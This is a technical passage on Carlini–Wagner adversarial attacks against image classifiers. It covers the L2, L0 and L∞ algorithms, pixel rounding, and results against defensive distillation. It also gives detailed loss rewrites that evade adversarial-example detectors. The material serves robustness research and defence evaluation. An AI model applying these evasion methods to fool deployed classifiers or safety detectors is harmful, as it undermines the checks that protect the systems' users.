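Later evidence favours leaving tanh out. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) split well-known attacks into interchangeable parts and recombined them into 576 attacks. They ran these on seven datasets, four of which held records of network traffic, websites or malware instead of images. For each part, they tested whether one option beat another under a given condition, such as a dataset or distance. On ordinary models, 86 of the comparisons involving the tanh change of variables were statistically significant, and all 86 favoured leaving it out. These comparisons overlap because they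 divide up the same runs in different ways, so they are not 86 separate findings.

The disadvantage was clearest for L∞ attacks on MNIST, perhaps because the slope varies with pixel value. An L∞ attack in their framework moves every variable by the same amount. Equal steps in *w* change grey pixels a lot and black or white ones hardly at all, so the attack uses its allowed change unevenly.

### The L2 attack

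For a chosen target class *t*, the L2 attack minimises:

‖½(tanh(*w*) + 1) − *x*‖₂² + *c*·*f*(½(tanh(*w*) + 1))

Here *f* is the margin loss. The full procedure is as follows:

1. Set *c* to a small value, such as 0.001.
2. Convert the original image to *w* = arctanh(2*x* − 1).
3. Run Adam for up to 10,000 iterations. After each one, check whether the network now chooses *t*, and keep the image if it is the closest success so far.
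4. Raise *c* if the run produced no success, and lower it if it did.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the search has tried 20 values of *c*.
6. Run the descent again from several random starting points near the original image. Draw them from a ball whose radius is the distance of the closest adversarial example found so far.
7. Round the pixels to whole brightness levels, repair the image if rounding has undone the attack, and return it.

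Because of step 3, the attack can return an image from any point on the optimiser's path. If the image crosses the boundary early and then drifts away, the attack still keeps the successful version closest to the original.

Carlini and Wagner tried ordinary gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, and Adam. All three found equally good solutions, but Adam was substantially faster. Sheatsley and colleagues compared four optimisers and found Adam the strongest, with half of 503 significant comparisons in its favour.

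The random starting points in step 6 reduce the risk that the search ends in a poor local minimum. In the first version of their paper, Carlini and Wagner reported that these restarts shortened the average distance by 12%. Sheatsley and colleagues tested a simpler form, a single random shift at the start, which helped in 51 of 83 significant comparisons. The shift was a poor choice for L0 attacks because it alters nearly every pixel and uses up most of the allowed changes at once.

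The code Carlini released does less than the full procedure. It has no random restarts and by default tries nine values of *c*. It multiplies *c* by 10 after each failure until one value succeeds, then switches to binary search. In the one-dimensional example earlier, where the smallest working value is 3, the first five attempts take *c* from 0.001 to 10, and the smallest working value the other four find is 3.25. Twenty attempts would come within 0.001 of 3. Published results for "the Carlini–Wagner attack" can therefore come from searches that differ considerably in how thorough they are.

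### Rounding to whole brightness levels

The optimiser treats each pixel as a real number, but an ordinary image file stores it as a whole number from 0 to 255. Carlini and Wagner ignore this during the search and round at the end, storing pixel *i* as the integer nearest to 255(*x*ᵢ + δᵢ).

Rounding matters more when an attack makes smaller changes. FGSM with ε = 0.1 moves each pixel by about 25 levels, and a rounding error of half a level rarely affects the outcome. The L2 attack on ImageNet found untargeted adversarial examples at an average distance of 0.32. Each image had 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values each, or 268,203 values. Spread evenly, a change of that size would move each value by 0.16 of a level, and rounding would restore the original image. An image stored in whole levels at a distance of 0.32 can differ from the original in at most about 6,700 values.

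When rounding undoes the attack, Carlini and Wagner try to repair the image with a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time, using only whole-number levels. They report that this search never failed, and their success rates count only rounded images.

*Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) reviewed 35 methods for attacking or verifying image classifiers and found that 34 searched over real-valued images and that 29 of those 34 did not deal with rounding at all. The review counts the Carlini–Wagner attack among the five that did, but notes that rounding followed by greedy repair reduces the problem without eliminating it. A real-valued adversarial example may have no whole-number neighbour that also fools the network, and the greedy search may miss one that does exist. Verifiers have the same problem, because a counterexample found among real-valued images may no longer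 be one after rounding.

*Walking on the Edge* (2019) observes that attacks had improved to the point where their changes were small enough for rounding to affect them heavily. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) replaces plain rounding with an optimisation. In its simplest form, this chooses whether to round each pixel's change up or down so that the changes are as hard to detect as possible while the image remains adversarial. Rounding is fairly easy for images because neighbouring brightness levels are nearly identical, whereas neighbouring entries in a word list may have nothing in common.

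### The L0 attack

Gradient descent cannot minimise L0 distance directly, because L0 counts a pixel altered by 0.001 the same as one altered by 1. Carlini and Wagner therefore use the L2 attack to decide which pixels to leave unchanged. For colour images, they count a pixel once if any of its three colour values changes.

The attack starts with every pixel free to change and repeats three steps:

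1. Run the L2 attack on the free pixels to get a successful change δ.
2. Compute the gradient *g* of the loss at the altered image, and use *g*ᵢδᵢ to estimate how much pixel *i* contributed to lowering the loss.
3. Return the pixel with the smallest contribution to its original value and freeze it there.

The attack stops when the L2 search fails, and returns the last successful image. Carlini and Wagner write step 3 as choosing the pixel with the smallest *g*ᵢδᵢ. Taken literally, this would freeze the most useful pixel, because the product is negative when changing a pixel lowers the loss. Their explanation shows that they meant the pixel with the smallest reduction in loss.

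Take three black pixels and a rival class that leads the target by 2.1 logits. Brightening the pixels cuts that lead by 4, 2 and 1 logits per unit respectively. The table follows the attack from one round to the next:

| Round | Change to each pixel | Reduction from each | Pixel to freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 | 1.60, 0.40, 0.10 | third |
| 2 | 0.42, 0.21, 0 | 1.68, 0.42, 0 | second |
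| 3 | 0.525, 0, 0 | 2.10, 0, 0 | first |

Once the first pixel is also frozen, the attack has no pixels left to change, so it returns the image from round 3. The number of altered pixels has fallen from three to one, while the L2 distance has risen from 0.46 to 0.525.

Carlini and Wagner found that the simpler rule of freezing the pixel with the smallest change δᵢ left 1.5 times as many altered pixels. A small change can matter a great deal if the network is sensitive to that pixel. Their method is still greedy, since it never releases a frozen pixel. It stops when it can remove no more pixels from the set, but a different, smaller set may exist.

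The Jacobian-based saliency map attack works in the opposite direction, starting with no altered pixels and adding the most promising ones. It therefore has to estimate which pixels will be useful before it has a working adversarial example. The Carlini–Wagner attack has a working example from the first round and can use it to measure what each pixel contributes.

Running the L2 attack from scratch for each frozen pixel would be slow, so each round begins from the previous round's solution, which is usually close to the new one. The attack also searches for *c* more quickly, starting at about 0.0001 and doubling it until the L2 attack succeeds. With these shortcuts, the L0 attack took about as long on MNIST and CIFAR-10 as the L2 attack run from a single starting point, but it was substantially slower on ImageNet.

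### The L∞ attack

L∞ does have a slope, but only with respect to the pixel that has changed most. Carlini and Wagner first tried minimising *c*·*f*(*x* + δ) + ‖δ‖∞ directly and got very poor results.

Suppose two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49. At each step, the loss term increases both changes by 0.01, and the distance term reduces the larger one by 0.02. After one step, the changes are 0.49 and 0.50. The distance term now acts on the second pixel, and after another step the changes are back at 0.50 and 0.49. The optimiser can repeat this cycle indefinitely without reducing the maximum change.

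To prevent this, they replaced the distance with a penalty on every change larger than a threshold τ:

minimise *c*·*f*(*x* + δ) + Σᵢ (|δᵢ| − τ)⁺

If τ is 0.45, the penalty reduces the changes to both pixels at the same time and stops acting on each pixel once its change falls below τ. Carlini and Wagner print δᵢ without the absolute value, which would leave darkened pixels unpenalised, so they presumably meant |δᵢ|.

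The L∞ attack starts with a threshold τ of 1. Whenever it finds an adversarial example with every change below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from that solution. It stops when it cannot get all the changes below τ. Reaching 0.16, a typical distance on MNIST, takes 18 reductions, and reaching 0.004 takes 53. Because τ falls in steps of 10%, the attack can stop slightly short of the best result. Like the L0 attack, it finds the constant *c* by doubling it, and it runs about as fast as the L2 attack does with one starting point.

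Software that carries the attack's name does not always follow this procedure. In the library described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the "Carlini & Wagner L∞" attack takes a limit ε from the user and looks for an adversarial example within it. A change of variables similar to the tanh formula keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. This makes it a fixed-budget attack rather than a minimum-distance attack like the original. According to the documentation, the original differs from this version and takes more computation.

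### Results on undefended networks

Carlini and Wagner tested the attacks on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the Inception v3 network classified correctly. Besides the attacks introduced earlier, they ran iterative gradient sign, which repeats the FGSM step in increments of 1/256. For both gradient-sign methods, they searched for the smallest ε that worked.

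The first table gives mean distances for a random target class. Where an attack succeeded less than 100% of the time, the success rate is in brackets and the mean covers only the successes.

| Distance | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Carlini–Wagner | **16** | **13** | **410** |
| L0 | Saliency map, using logits | 56 | 58 | (0%) |
| L0 | Saliency map, using probabilities | 45 | 110 | (0%) |
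| L2 | Carlini–Wagner | 1.76 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| L∞ | Carlini–Wagner | **0.16** | **0.013** | **0.006** |
| L∞ | Iterative gradient sign | 0.19 | 0.014 | 0.01 (99%) |
| L∞ | FGSM | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |

DeepFool is untargeted, so the next table compares it with the Carlini–Wagner attack run against the easiest target class on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and without a target on ImageNet.

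| Distance | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | Carlini–Wagner | **1.36** | **0.17** | **0.32** |
| L2 | DeepFool | 2.11 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| L∞ | Carlini–Wagner | **0.13** | 0.0092 | 0.004 |
| L∞ | Iterative gradient sign | 0.14 | **0.0078** | 0.004 |
| L∞ | FGSM | 0.22 | 0.015 (99%) | 0.004 |

The three Carlini–Wagner attacks succeeded on every image in these tests, including against the hardest targets. FGSM's success rate against those targets was 0% on MNIST and 1% on CIFAR-10.

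The advantage was largest under L0. Against the hardest CIFAR-10 targets, the attack changed 24 pixels on average, compared with 150 for the better version of the saliency map attack. The ImageNet comparison is less informative because Carlini and Wagner could not run the saliency map attack there and recorded it as always failing. That attack examines every pair of pixel values at each step, which would take about 2³⁶ operations on images of that size. Their own attack changed 410 of 89,401 pixels for a random target, or about 0.5%, compared with 2% on MNIST.

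Carlini and Wagner say their L0 and L2 distances are 2 to 10 times lower than those of earlier attacks. DeepFool's L2 distances are larger by a factor within that range on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but by a factor of only about 1.6 on MNIST. The first version of the paper also included L-BFGS, tested on somewhat different networks. With random targets, L-BFGS needed an average distance of 3.24 on MNIST, against 1.51 for the new attack. On CIFAR-10 the averages were 3.13 and 0.31, and L-BFGS succeeded only 83% of the time.

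Under L∞, the Carlini–Wagner attack generally improved only slightly on iterative gradient sign. For the easiest CIFAR-10 targets it did worse, finding examples at 0.0092, while iterative gradient sign found them at 0.0078, or about 2 brightness levels. This contradicts the paper's statement that its attacks found closer examples for every distance and dataset. On ImageNet, the untargeted attacks all tied at 0.004. That is about one brightness level, the smallest possible difference between two images stored in whole levels, so a better attack could not have shown an advantage. The Carlini–Wagner attack had a clearer advantage on harder tasks. For the least likely ImageNet class it needed 0.01, compared with 0.03 for iterative gradient sign, which also failed on 2% of the images.

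Carlini and Wagner also write that they could give an ImageNet photograph any desired label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel, which changes a pixel value by one level. Their average distances match a change of that size only for untargeted attacks. The average is 0.006, or about one and a half levels, for a random target and about two and a half levels for the least likely class.

The mean L2 distance for MNIST with a random target is 1.76 here but 3.47 in the comparison of loss functions, and Carlini and Wagner do not explain the gap. The earlier table may give squared distances, since the attack minimises squared distance. The square roots of its three f6 results are 1.39, 1.86 and 2.46, close to the 1.36, 1.76 and 2.60 in the later test. If it does, the extra distance needed with f1 would be about 12% to 14%, not 25% to 29%, and the differences between the three pixel methods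 would shrink in the same way. The ranking of the losses that always succeeded would probably stay the same.

Carlini and Wagner also ran their attacks on an all-black image, changing it until the network classified it as each digit. Papernot and colleagues had earlier done this with the saliency map attack, and a person could recognise the target in the results for 0, 2, 3 and 5. None of the results from Carlini and Wagner's attacks was recognisable. The saliency map attack, which is weaker, had changed many more pixels than necessary, so its recognisable results do not show that the network had learned the shapes of those digits.

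### Running time

Finding closer examples took more computation. Carlini and Wagner estimated that their L2 and L∞ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, and about 10 times slower than iterative gradient sign. The L0 attack was 2 to 10 times slower than the saliency map attack, even after they had made the latter 50 times faster. They declined to publish exact times because only some of their programs processed many images in parallel, and parallel processing alone made their L2 attack 10 to 100 times faster.

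No attack took more than a few minutes per image, which is fast enough for an attacker altering one image or an evaluator testing a thousand. Adversarial training needs a faster attack because it requires new examples throughout training. Rony (2019), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks*, considered the Carlini–Wagner attack impractical for this purpose and proposed a faster minimum-distance attack.

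## Defensive distillation and the transfer test

Carlini and Wagner used their attacks to re-examine defensive distillation, which had appeared to cut the success rate of the saliency map attack on MNIST from about 95% to 0.5%. Ordinary distillation compresses a model by training a small network on the probabilities that a large one assigns, instead of on the true labels. The probabilities carry extra information. If the large network gives a badly written digit a 60% chance of being a 7 and a 40% chance of being a 1, the small one learns that the two digits can look alike. Defensive distillation uses two networks of the same size, and its aim is resistance to attack instead of compression.

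### The four steps

The defence adds a constant to the softmax function, the temperature *T*, which divides every logit:

*F*(*x*)ᵢ = exp(*Z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*Z*ⱼ/*T*)

At a temperature of 1, logits of 7, 2 and 1 become probabilities of 0.991, 0.007 and 0.002. At 100 they become 0.346, 0.329 and 0.326, which is almost an even split. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the ordinary labels with the softmax at temperature *T*.
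2. Run the teacher on every training image, still at *T*, and record its probabilities as "soft labels".
3. Train a second network of the same design on the soft labels, again at *T*.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* tested distilled networks with 900 targeted attacks per dataset, each limited to altering 112 pixel values. Accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed. At *T* = 20, it fell from 99.51% to 99.05% on MNIST and rose from 80.95% to 81.39% on CIFAR-10.

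The paper attributed the protection to smoothness. If the logits stay fixed, raising the temperature shrinks the gradient of every probability, and the defence's inventors expected the trained weights to preserve this effect after *T* returned to 1. Their measurements seemed to support this. On the CIFAR-10 network distilled at *T* = 100, the average gradient was smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 test images, compared with 8 on the undistilled network. They also argued that the defence would not start an arms race, because existing attacks were "approximately optimal regardless of the targeted model".

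Another of their measurements, the average share of pixels that the attack had to change on MNIST, rose from 1.55% to 14.08%. This rise probably reflects the attack's limits more than the network's robustness, because the attack gave up after changing 112 of 784 pixels (14.29%) and was failing almost every time when the average reached 14.08%.

### Why the earlier attacks failed

Training at a high temperature makes the logits larger, because the network still has to match its labels. At *T* = 100, it can reach a probability of 0.991 only by producing logits such as 700, 200 and 100. Carlini and Wagner found that the mean L1 norm of the logits (the sum of their absolute values) was 5.8 on the undistilled network and 482 on the one distilled at *T* = 100.

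When the temperature returns to 1, these enlarged logits go into the softmax undivided, so the network's probabilities and gradients round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, like those of the very confident model described earlier. The defence's inventors had also used 32-bit arithmetic, which loses precision below about 10⁻³⁸, so most of the gradients they recorded were at or beyond its limits. A zero gradient at the original image does not mean that the class boundary is far away, because a function can have zero slope at its start and still jump from 0 to 1 at a distance of 3.

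L-BFGS and DeepFool failed because they had no gradient to follow. So did the version of the saliency map attack that the defence's inventors had used, which relies on the softmax probabilities. L-BFGS worked again when Carlini and Wagner gave it a loss based on logits, and they note that dividing the logits by *T* before the softmax would also have fixed it.

The original saliency map attack also failed, although rounding could not have stopped it because it uses the logits directly. It tests whether a change lowers the other classes' scores by adding up their logits, so every class counts equally. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 10, the target 5 and a third class −100, and that changing some pixels would add 10 to the target and 15 to the third class. The target would then have the highest logit, at 15, while the third class, at −85, would still have practically no chance. The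 attack rejects these pixels because the sum of the other logits would rise.

Carlini and Wagner argue that distillation magnifies this flaw by enlarging the logits. But larger logits alone can't be the explanation, because multiplying every logit by 100 would multiply both of the attack's quantities by 100, and it would choose the same pixels. The distilled network's logits must also respond to the pixels in different proportions from the undistilled network's, which Carlini and Wagner did not measure.

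FGSM's failure is another sign that distillation does more than rescale the logits. The attack initially fails because the gradient is zero, but it still fails after the logits are divided by *T*, and Carlini and Wagner say they cannot explain why.

### The first break

Before introducing the Carlini–Wagner attack, Carlini and Wagner (2016) broke the defence on MNIST with a simpler one, a modified saliency map attack. They described it in July 2016 in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They divided the logits by *T* so that the gradients did not vanish, then took gradients of the softmax probabilities so that very unlikely classes counted for little. They also simplified the formula for scoring pixels and searched for one pixel at a time instead of a pair.

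At *T* = 100, the modified attack reached its target 96.4% of the time and changed 36.4 pixels on average. On an undistilled network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner warn that this comparison is not entirely fair, because they had adjusted the attack to suit distilled networks. They advise anyone proposing a defence to find out *why* an attack fails on it, since the cause may be superficial.

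### The full attack

The margin loss avoids both problems without needing to know the temperature. As shown earlier, larger logits do not flatten it, and a class at −100 has no influence because only the target and its strongest rival count. Carlini and Wagner trained distilled networks at *T* = 100, and all three attacks succeeded on every image. The table gives mean distances for a random target:

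| Distance | Dataset | Undistilled | Distilled | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | MNIST | 16 | 19 | 19% |
| L0 | CIFAR-10 | 13 | 15 | 15% |
| L2 | MNIST | 1.76 | 2.2 | 25% |
| L2 | CIFAR-10 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 82% |
| L∞ | MNIST | 0.16 | 0.18 | 13% |
| L∞ | CIFAR-10 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 77% |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added almost no value and that their L∞ attack did about equally well on distilled and undistilled networks. This fits the MNIST results, but on CIFAR-10 the L∞ distance for the hardest targets doubled from 0.019 to 0.038. The new distances are still small. A distance of 0.023, for example, is about six brightness levels out of 255. For the easiest CIFAR-10 targets, the paper gives an L∞ distance of 0.002 after distillation, down from 0.0092, but this is only half a brightness level and is probably a misprint.

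Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, tested distilled networks with the Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted class and no gradients. It starts from an image that the network already misclassifies, such as random noise, and takes small random steps towards the original, keeping those that leave the image misclassified. Distillation raised the median L2 distance from the original by about 8% on MNIST and 52% on CIFAR-10, after converting the squared distances they reported. Hiding gradients cannot weaken this attack, so the rise on CIFAR-10 is probably real, but it is far too small to support the original claims for the defence.

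If distillation made networks more robust, a higher temperature should push adversarial examples further away. Carlini and Wagner trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found a correlation of −0.05 between temperature and mean L2 distance. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, later ran the L2 attack on their own distilled MNIST networks. The next table sets their distances beside the success rates that the defence's inventors had reported for the saliency map attack:

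| Temperature | Saliency map attack: success | Carlini–Wagner attack: mean L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 1.94 |
| 10 | 6.78% | 2.18 |
| 20 | 1.34% | 2.11 |
| 50 | 1.45% | 2.11 |
| 100 | 0.45% | 2.30 |

The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded at least 99.9% of the time at each of these temperatures. Across all eleven temperatures that Chen and colleagues tried, the correlation between temperature and distance is about 0.46, but with so few networks this is weak evidence of a trend. At *T* = 70 the distance was 1.96, almost the same as at *T* = 1.

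### High-confidence examples as a test

Carlini and Wagner also broke the defence without attacking the distilled network directly. They made adversarial examples on an undefended network and checked whether the distilled one misclassified them too. They argue that a defence must prevent such transfer, because otherwise an attacker can make the examples on a model that is easier to attack.

Raising the confidence parameter κ, the margin by which the target class's logit must exceed every other logit, makes an adversarial example more likely to transfer to a second model. Suppose that, along some direction from the original input, the boundary with the target class lies at a distance of 3 on the first model and 3.6 on the second, and that past the boundary the target's lead on the first model grows by 2 logits per unit of distance. With κ = 0, an attack on the first model stops at 3, and the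 second model still classifies the input correctly. With κ = 2, the attack continues to 4, where both models output the target class.

For a baseline, Carlini and Wagner trained two undefended MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data. The transfer rate rose steadily with κ and approached 100% at about κ = 20. When they distilled the second network, the rate reached 100% only at κ = 40. They do not report how far the examples were from the original images at that setting, so the result shows that transferred examples defeat the defence but not how small a change is enough.

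Later tests also found high transfer rates, though below 100%. Chen and colleagues found that the Carlini–Wagner attack's transfer rate to a distilled MNIST network peaked at 87.4%, at κ = 40. Their own attack, which adds the sum of the absolute pixel changes to the distance term, reached 98.6% at κ = 50. *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports nearly 98% at κ = 50 using a different optimiser. Both papers report that raising κ too far reduces the rate, because the required lead then becomes hard to reach even on the undefended network.

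The test is most useful when a defence makes gradients unusable, since it needs only the defended model's answers. It can also expose a faulty direct attack. An attacker who knows everything about a model can still use transferred examples, so a direct attack that does worse than transfer must be missing examples that exist. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), for example, Papernot and his co-authors trained an undistilled substitute to imitate a distilled network. FGSM failed when applied directly to the distilled network, but the examples it made on the substitute succeeded at every temperature they tried (5, 10 and 100).

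In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accepted that both transfer and optimisation attacks could evade their original defence. Their new version keeps the temperature at 1 and trains the network to put uncertain inputs in an extra "outlier" class. On MNIST, transferred examples fooled the network about as often as direct attacks did. They took this as evidence that the new version was less likely to be masking its gradients. They described the evaluation as preliminary, and an optimisation attack could still evade the new version at some settings of κ.

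### When examples do not transfer

A failure to transfer is much weaker evidence than a success. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) points out that transfer depends heavily on how similar the two models are. For example, a defence that alters each image before classifying it may be vulnerable to different adversarial examples than the original model is. Examples made on the original would then fail against the defence, and it would look robust.

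A failed transfer attack can make defensive distillation look stronger than it is. With κ = 0, few examples transferred to Chen and colleagues' distilled network, although direct attacks broke such networks almost every time. Even with the best κ, the Carlini–Wagner attack transferred only 30.5% of the time for the hardest targets, while Chen and colleagues' own attack reached 87%. An evaluator who had tried only the Carlini–Wagner attack might have credited the defence with most of that difference.

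## Rewriting the loss to defeat detectors

Defensive distillation was designed to make a network classify adversarial examples correctly. By 2017, several groups had turned to detecting such inputs and refusing to classify them, which seemed easier. A detector gives each input a score, and the system rejects the input if the score passes a threshold. An attacker must then find an image that the classifier assigns to the target class and the detector accepts.

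In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven recent papers and defeated all of them, mainly with the L2 attack. For the hardest detectors, they rewrote the attack's loss to include evading the detector as well as fooling the classifier, and left the distance measure, the optimiser and the search for *c* mostly unchanged.

### Three attackers

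Carlini and Wagner tested the detectors against three attackers. The oblivious attacker does not know that a detector exists and attacks only the classifier. The white-box attacker knows the parameters of both the classifier and the detector. The black-box attacker knows which kind of detector the defender uses and how it was trained, but does not have its parameters or the exact training data. This attacker trains a substitute on other data, makes high-confidence adversarial examples against it, and relies on those examples also fooling the defender's system.

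The black-box test is informative only for detectors that catch the oblivious attacker's examples but fail against the white-box attacker. A detector that misses the oblivious attacker's examples has already failed, and one that stops the white-box attacker will also stop the black-box attacker.

Carlini and Wagner held their attacks to a demanding standard. They assumed that the defender would tolerate rejecting half of all valid images, and counted a detector as beaten only if it then caught no more than half of the adversarial ones, which is no better than chance. A real system would probably have to keep the share of valid images it rejects well under 1%, so a much weaker attack would defeat it.

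### A classifier with one extra class

Grosse and colleagues added an eleventh class, "adversarial", to a ten-class digit classifier and retrained it on both ordinary digits and adversarial examples. Gong and colleagues left the classifier unchanged and trained a second network to distinguish ordinary images from adversarial ones. Against an attacker unaware of the detectors, and after training on examples from the Carlini–Wagner attack, they caught 98.5% and 98% of new ones on MNIST. They also caught targeted examples after training only on untargeted ones, and high-confidence examples after training only on low-confidence ones.

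Grosse's defended network is still an ordinary classifier, so the white-box attacker can run the L2 attack on it unchanged. Gong's detector is a separate network, and Carlini and Wagner combined it with the classifier into a single function, G, that has the same form as Grosse's network:

G(*x*)ᵢ = Z_F(*x*)ᵢ for each ordinary class *i* from 1 to *N*

G(*x*)_{N+1} = (Z_D(*x*) + 1) · maxᵢ Z_F(*x*)ᵢ

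Here Z_F(*x*) is the vector of the classifier's logits, and Z_D(*x*) is the detector's logit, which is positive when the detector classifies the image as adversarial. When Z_D is positive, the extra class scores higher than every ordinary class, so G outputs "adversarial". When Z_D is negative, the extra class scores lower than the classifier's top class, so G outputs the same class as the classifier.

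The next table follows an attack from class A to class B on a three-class example, using the margin loss on G with κ = 0:

| Stage | Logits of A, B, C | Z_D | Score of the extra class | G's answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 7, 2, 1 | −1 | 0 | A | 5 |
| Classifier fooled, detector not | 3, 5, 1 | 0.4 | 7 | adversarial | 2 |
| Both fooled | 3, 5, 1 | −0.2 | 4 | B | 0 |

The ordinary attack would stop at the second stage, where B already leads A by 2 logits. On G, the extra class now leads B by 2 logits, so the loss is still 2 and its gradient comes mainly through the detector. Any image that G assigns to B is also classified as B by the original network and is not flagged by the detector.

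Carlini and Wagner made this formula "mostly linear" so that a single constant *c* could suit the whole search, as with the original losses. For this reason, they used the detector's logit instead of its probability. Suppose the detector's logit starts at 10 and has to fall to 0. The slope of the probability with respect to the logit rises from about 0.00005 to 0.25, a 5,500-fold change. The slope of G's extra score with respect to the same logit is the classifier's top logit, which falls from 7 to 5 in the example above.

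The formula works only if the classifier's top logit is positive, a condition Carlini and Wagner do not mention. If that logit is −2 and the detector's is 0.5, the extra class scores −3, so G assigns the input to an ordinary class even though the detector has flagged it. Adding a large enough constant to all the classifier's logits fixes this without changing its probabilities.

The white-box attack succeeded on every image against both detectors. The mean L2 distance rose from 2.05 to 2.26 (10%) against Grosse's detector and to 2.31 (13%) against Gong's. A detector that stopped 98% of the examples from an attacker unaware of it therefore forced an informed attacker to distort images only slightly more.

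The black-box test gave a similar result for Grosse's detector. Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, attacked a model trained on one half and tested the resulting adversarial examples on a model trained on the other. They also ran the test on undefended models for comparison, because adversarial examples need larger changes to transfer between models even when there is no detector. The attack succeeded 98% of the time in both cases, at a mean distance of 5.1 without the detector and 5.3 with it.

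### A detector inside the network

Metzen and colleagues attached their detector to the inner layers of the classifier, expecting adversarial examples to leave traces there. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt it on a 32-layer network for CIFAR-10 and confirmed that it caught 99% of examples made by simple attacks such as FGSM and the saliency map attack.

The detector did much worse on the Carlini–Wagner attack, even though the attacker did not know about it and it had trained on examples from that attack. The best version caught 81% of the adversarial examples and wrongly rejected 28% of valid images. Carlini and Wagner found the detector hard to train. They tried more parameters, extra regularisation, other positions in the network and several detectors at once, but none of these helped substantially.

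For the white-box test, Carlini and Wagner reused G. The mean distance rose 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, but the altered images still looked identical to the originals. In the black-box test, where the attacker knew the classifier but not the detector, low-confidence examples evaded a second detector 84% of the time. High-confidence examples evaded it 98% of the time, at a distance a further 28% larger.

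Carlini and Wagner write that neural-network detectors add much less robustness on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Their summary of results does not support this, since it lists CIFAR-10 increases of 24% for Gong's detector and 34% for Metzen's. The claim is true only of absolute distances, which are about ten times smaller on CIFAR-10.

### A penalty for unusual inputs

Feinman and colleagues proposed a detector based on kernel density estimation. It looks at the output of the network's last hidden layer, *h*(*x*), and measures how close it lies to the outputs for training images of the class that the network has chosen:

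KDE(*x*) = (1/|X_t|) · Σ exp(−‖*h*(*x*) − *h*(*s*)‖² / σ²)

The sum runs over the images *s* in X_t, the training images with label *t*, and σ sets how quickly the contribution of each one fades with distance. The detector rejects an image whose density is too low. (The formula printed in the paper lacks the minus sign and compares each training image with itself, but the surrounding description requires the form given here.)

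On CIFAR-10 this detector needed no special attack. In 80% of cases, the example found by the ordinary L2 attack had a *higher* density than the original image. On MNIST, however, the detector did catch such examples, so Carlini and Wagner added a second term to the loss:

minimise ‖*x* − *x*′‖₂² + *c*·(ℓ(*x*′) + ℓ₂(*x*′)), where ℓ₂(*x*′) = max(−log KDE(*x*′) − ε, 0)

The first term in the brackets, ℓ, is the margin loss. The second, ℓ₂, penalises low density and falls to zero once −log KDE is no greater than ε. Carlini and Wagner set ε to the median of −log KDE over the training images. An example with no penalty therefore has a density at least as high as that of half the training images, and a defender who rejected it for low density would also reject about half of all valid images.

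The logarithm keeps the penalty usable far from the training data. With a single training image and σ = 1, the density at distance *d* is exp(−*d*²). Its slope is about 0.7 at a distance of 1 but only about 10⁻¹⁰ at a distance of 5, which would give gradient descent almost no guidance. The negative logarithm is *d*², whose slope is 2 at the first distance and 10 at the second.

Carlini and Wagner ran the search in two stages. They first solved the problem without the penalty, which gave an image that fooled the classifier but usually not the detector. They then started from this image and minimised the full objective. Splitting the search let them use one value of *c* for crossing the class boundary and another for escaping detection. To save time in the second stage, they compared the image with a random sample of 100 training images instead of the full set.

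This attack worked, but the mean distance on MNIST rose from 2.05 to 3.81, an increase of 86%. Carlini and Wagner concede that people begin to notice changes of that size. They could not explain why the detector helped so much on MNIST and not at all on CIFAR-10. Keeping the detector's training data secret did not strengthen it. When the defender used 95% of the training images and the attacker had only the other 5%, the attack succeeded at the same distance.

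### The dropout detector

Feinman and colleagues' other detector uses dropout, a training technique that sets each neuron's output to zero at random, here with a probability of one half. Developers normally switch it off after training. Feinman and colleagues left it on, so that the network gives slightly different answers each time it sees an image, and expected those answers to vary more for adversarial examples than for valid images. They measured the variation as:

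U(*x*) = (average of ‖F_r(*x*)‖²) − ‖average of F_r(*x*)‖²

F_r(*x*) is the list of class probabilities from one random run, and both averages cover all the runs. Carlini and Wagner used 30 runs. If every run gives the same probabilities, U is zero. If 29 runs give class A a probability of 1 and one run gives class B a probability of 1, then U is 1 − (29² + 1²)/30², or about 0.064. The rejection threshold τ was 0.02, so one such run in 30 is enough for the detector to reject an image.

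With that threshold, the detector caught 96% of MNIST examples made by FGSM and the saliency map attack, while rejecting fewer than 1% of valid images. It caught 75% of high-confidence examples from an oblivious Carlini–Wagner attack.

For the white-box attack, Carlini and Wagner first tried the approach that had worked before. They built a combined classifier whose extra class had the score:

G(*x*)_{N+1} = (1 + U(*x*) − τ) · maxᵢ Z(*x*)ᵢ

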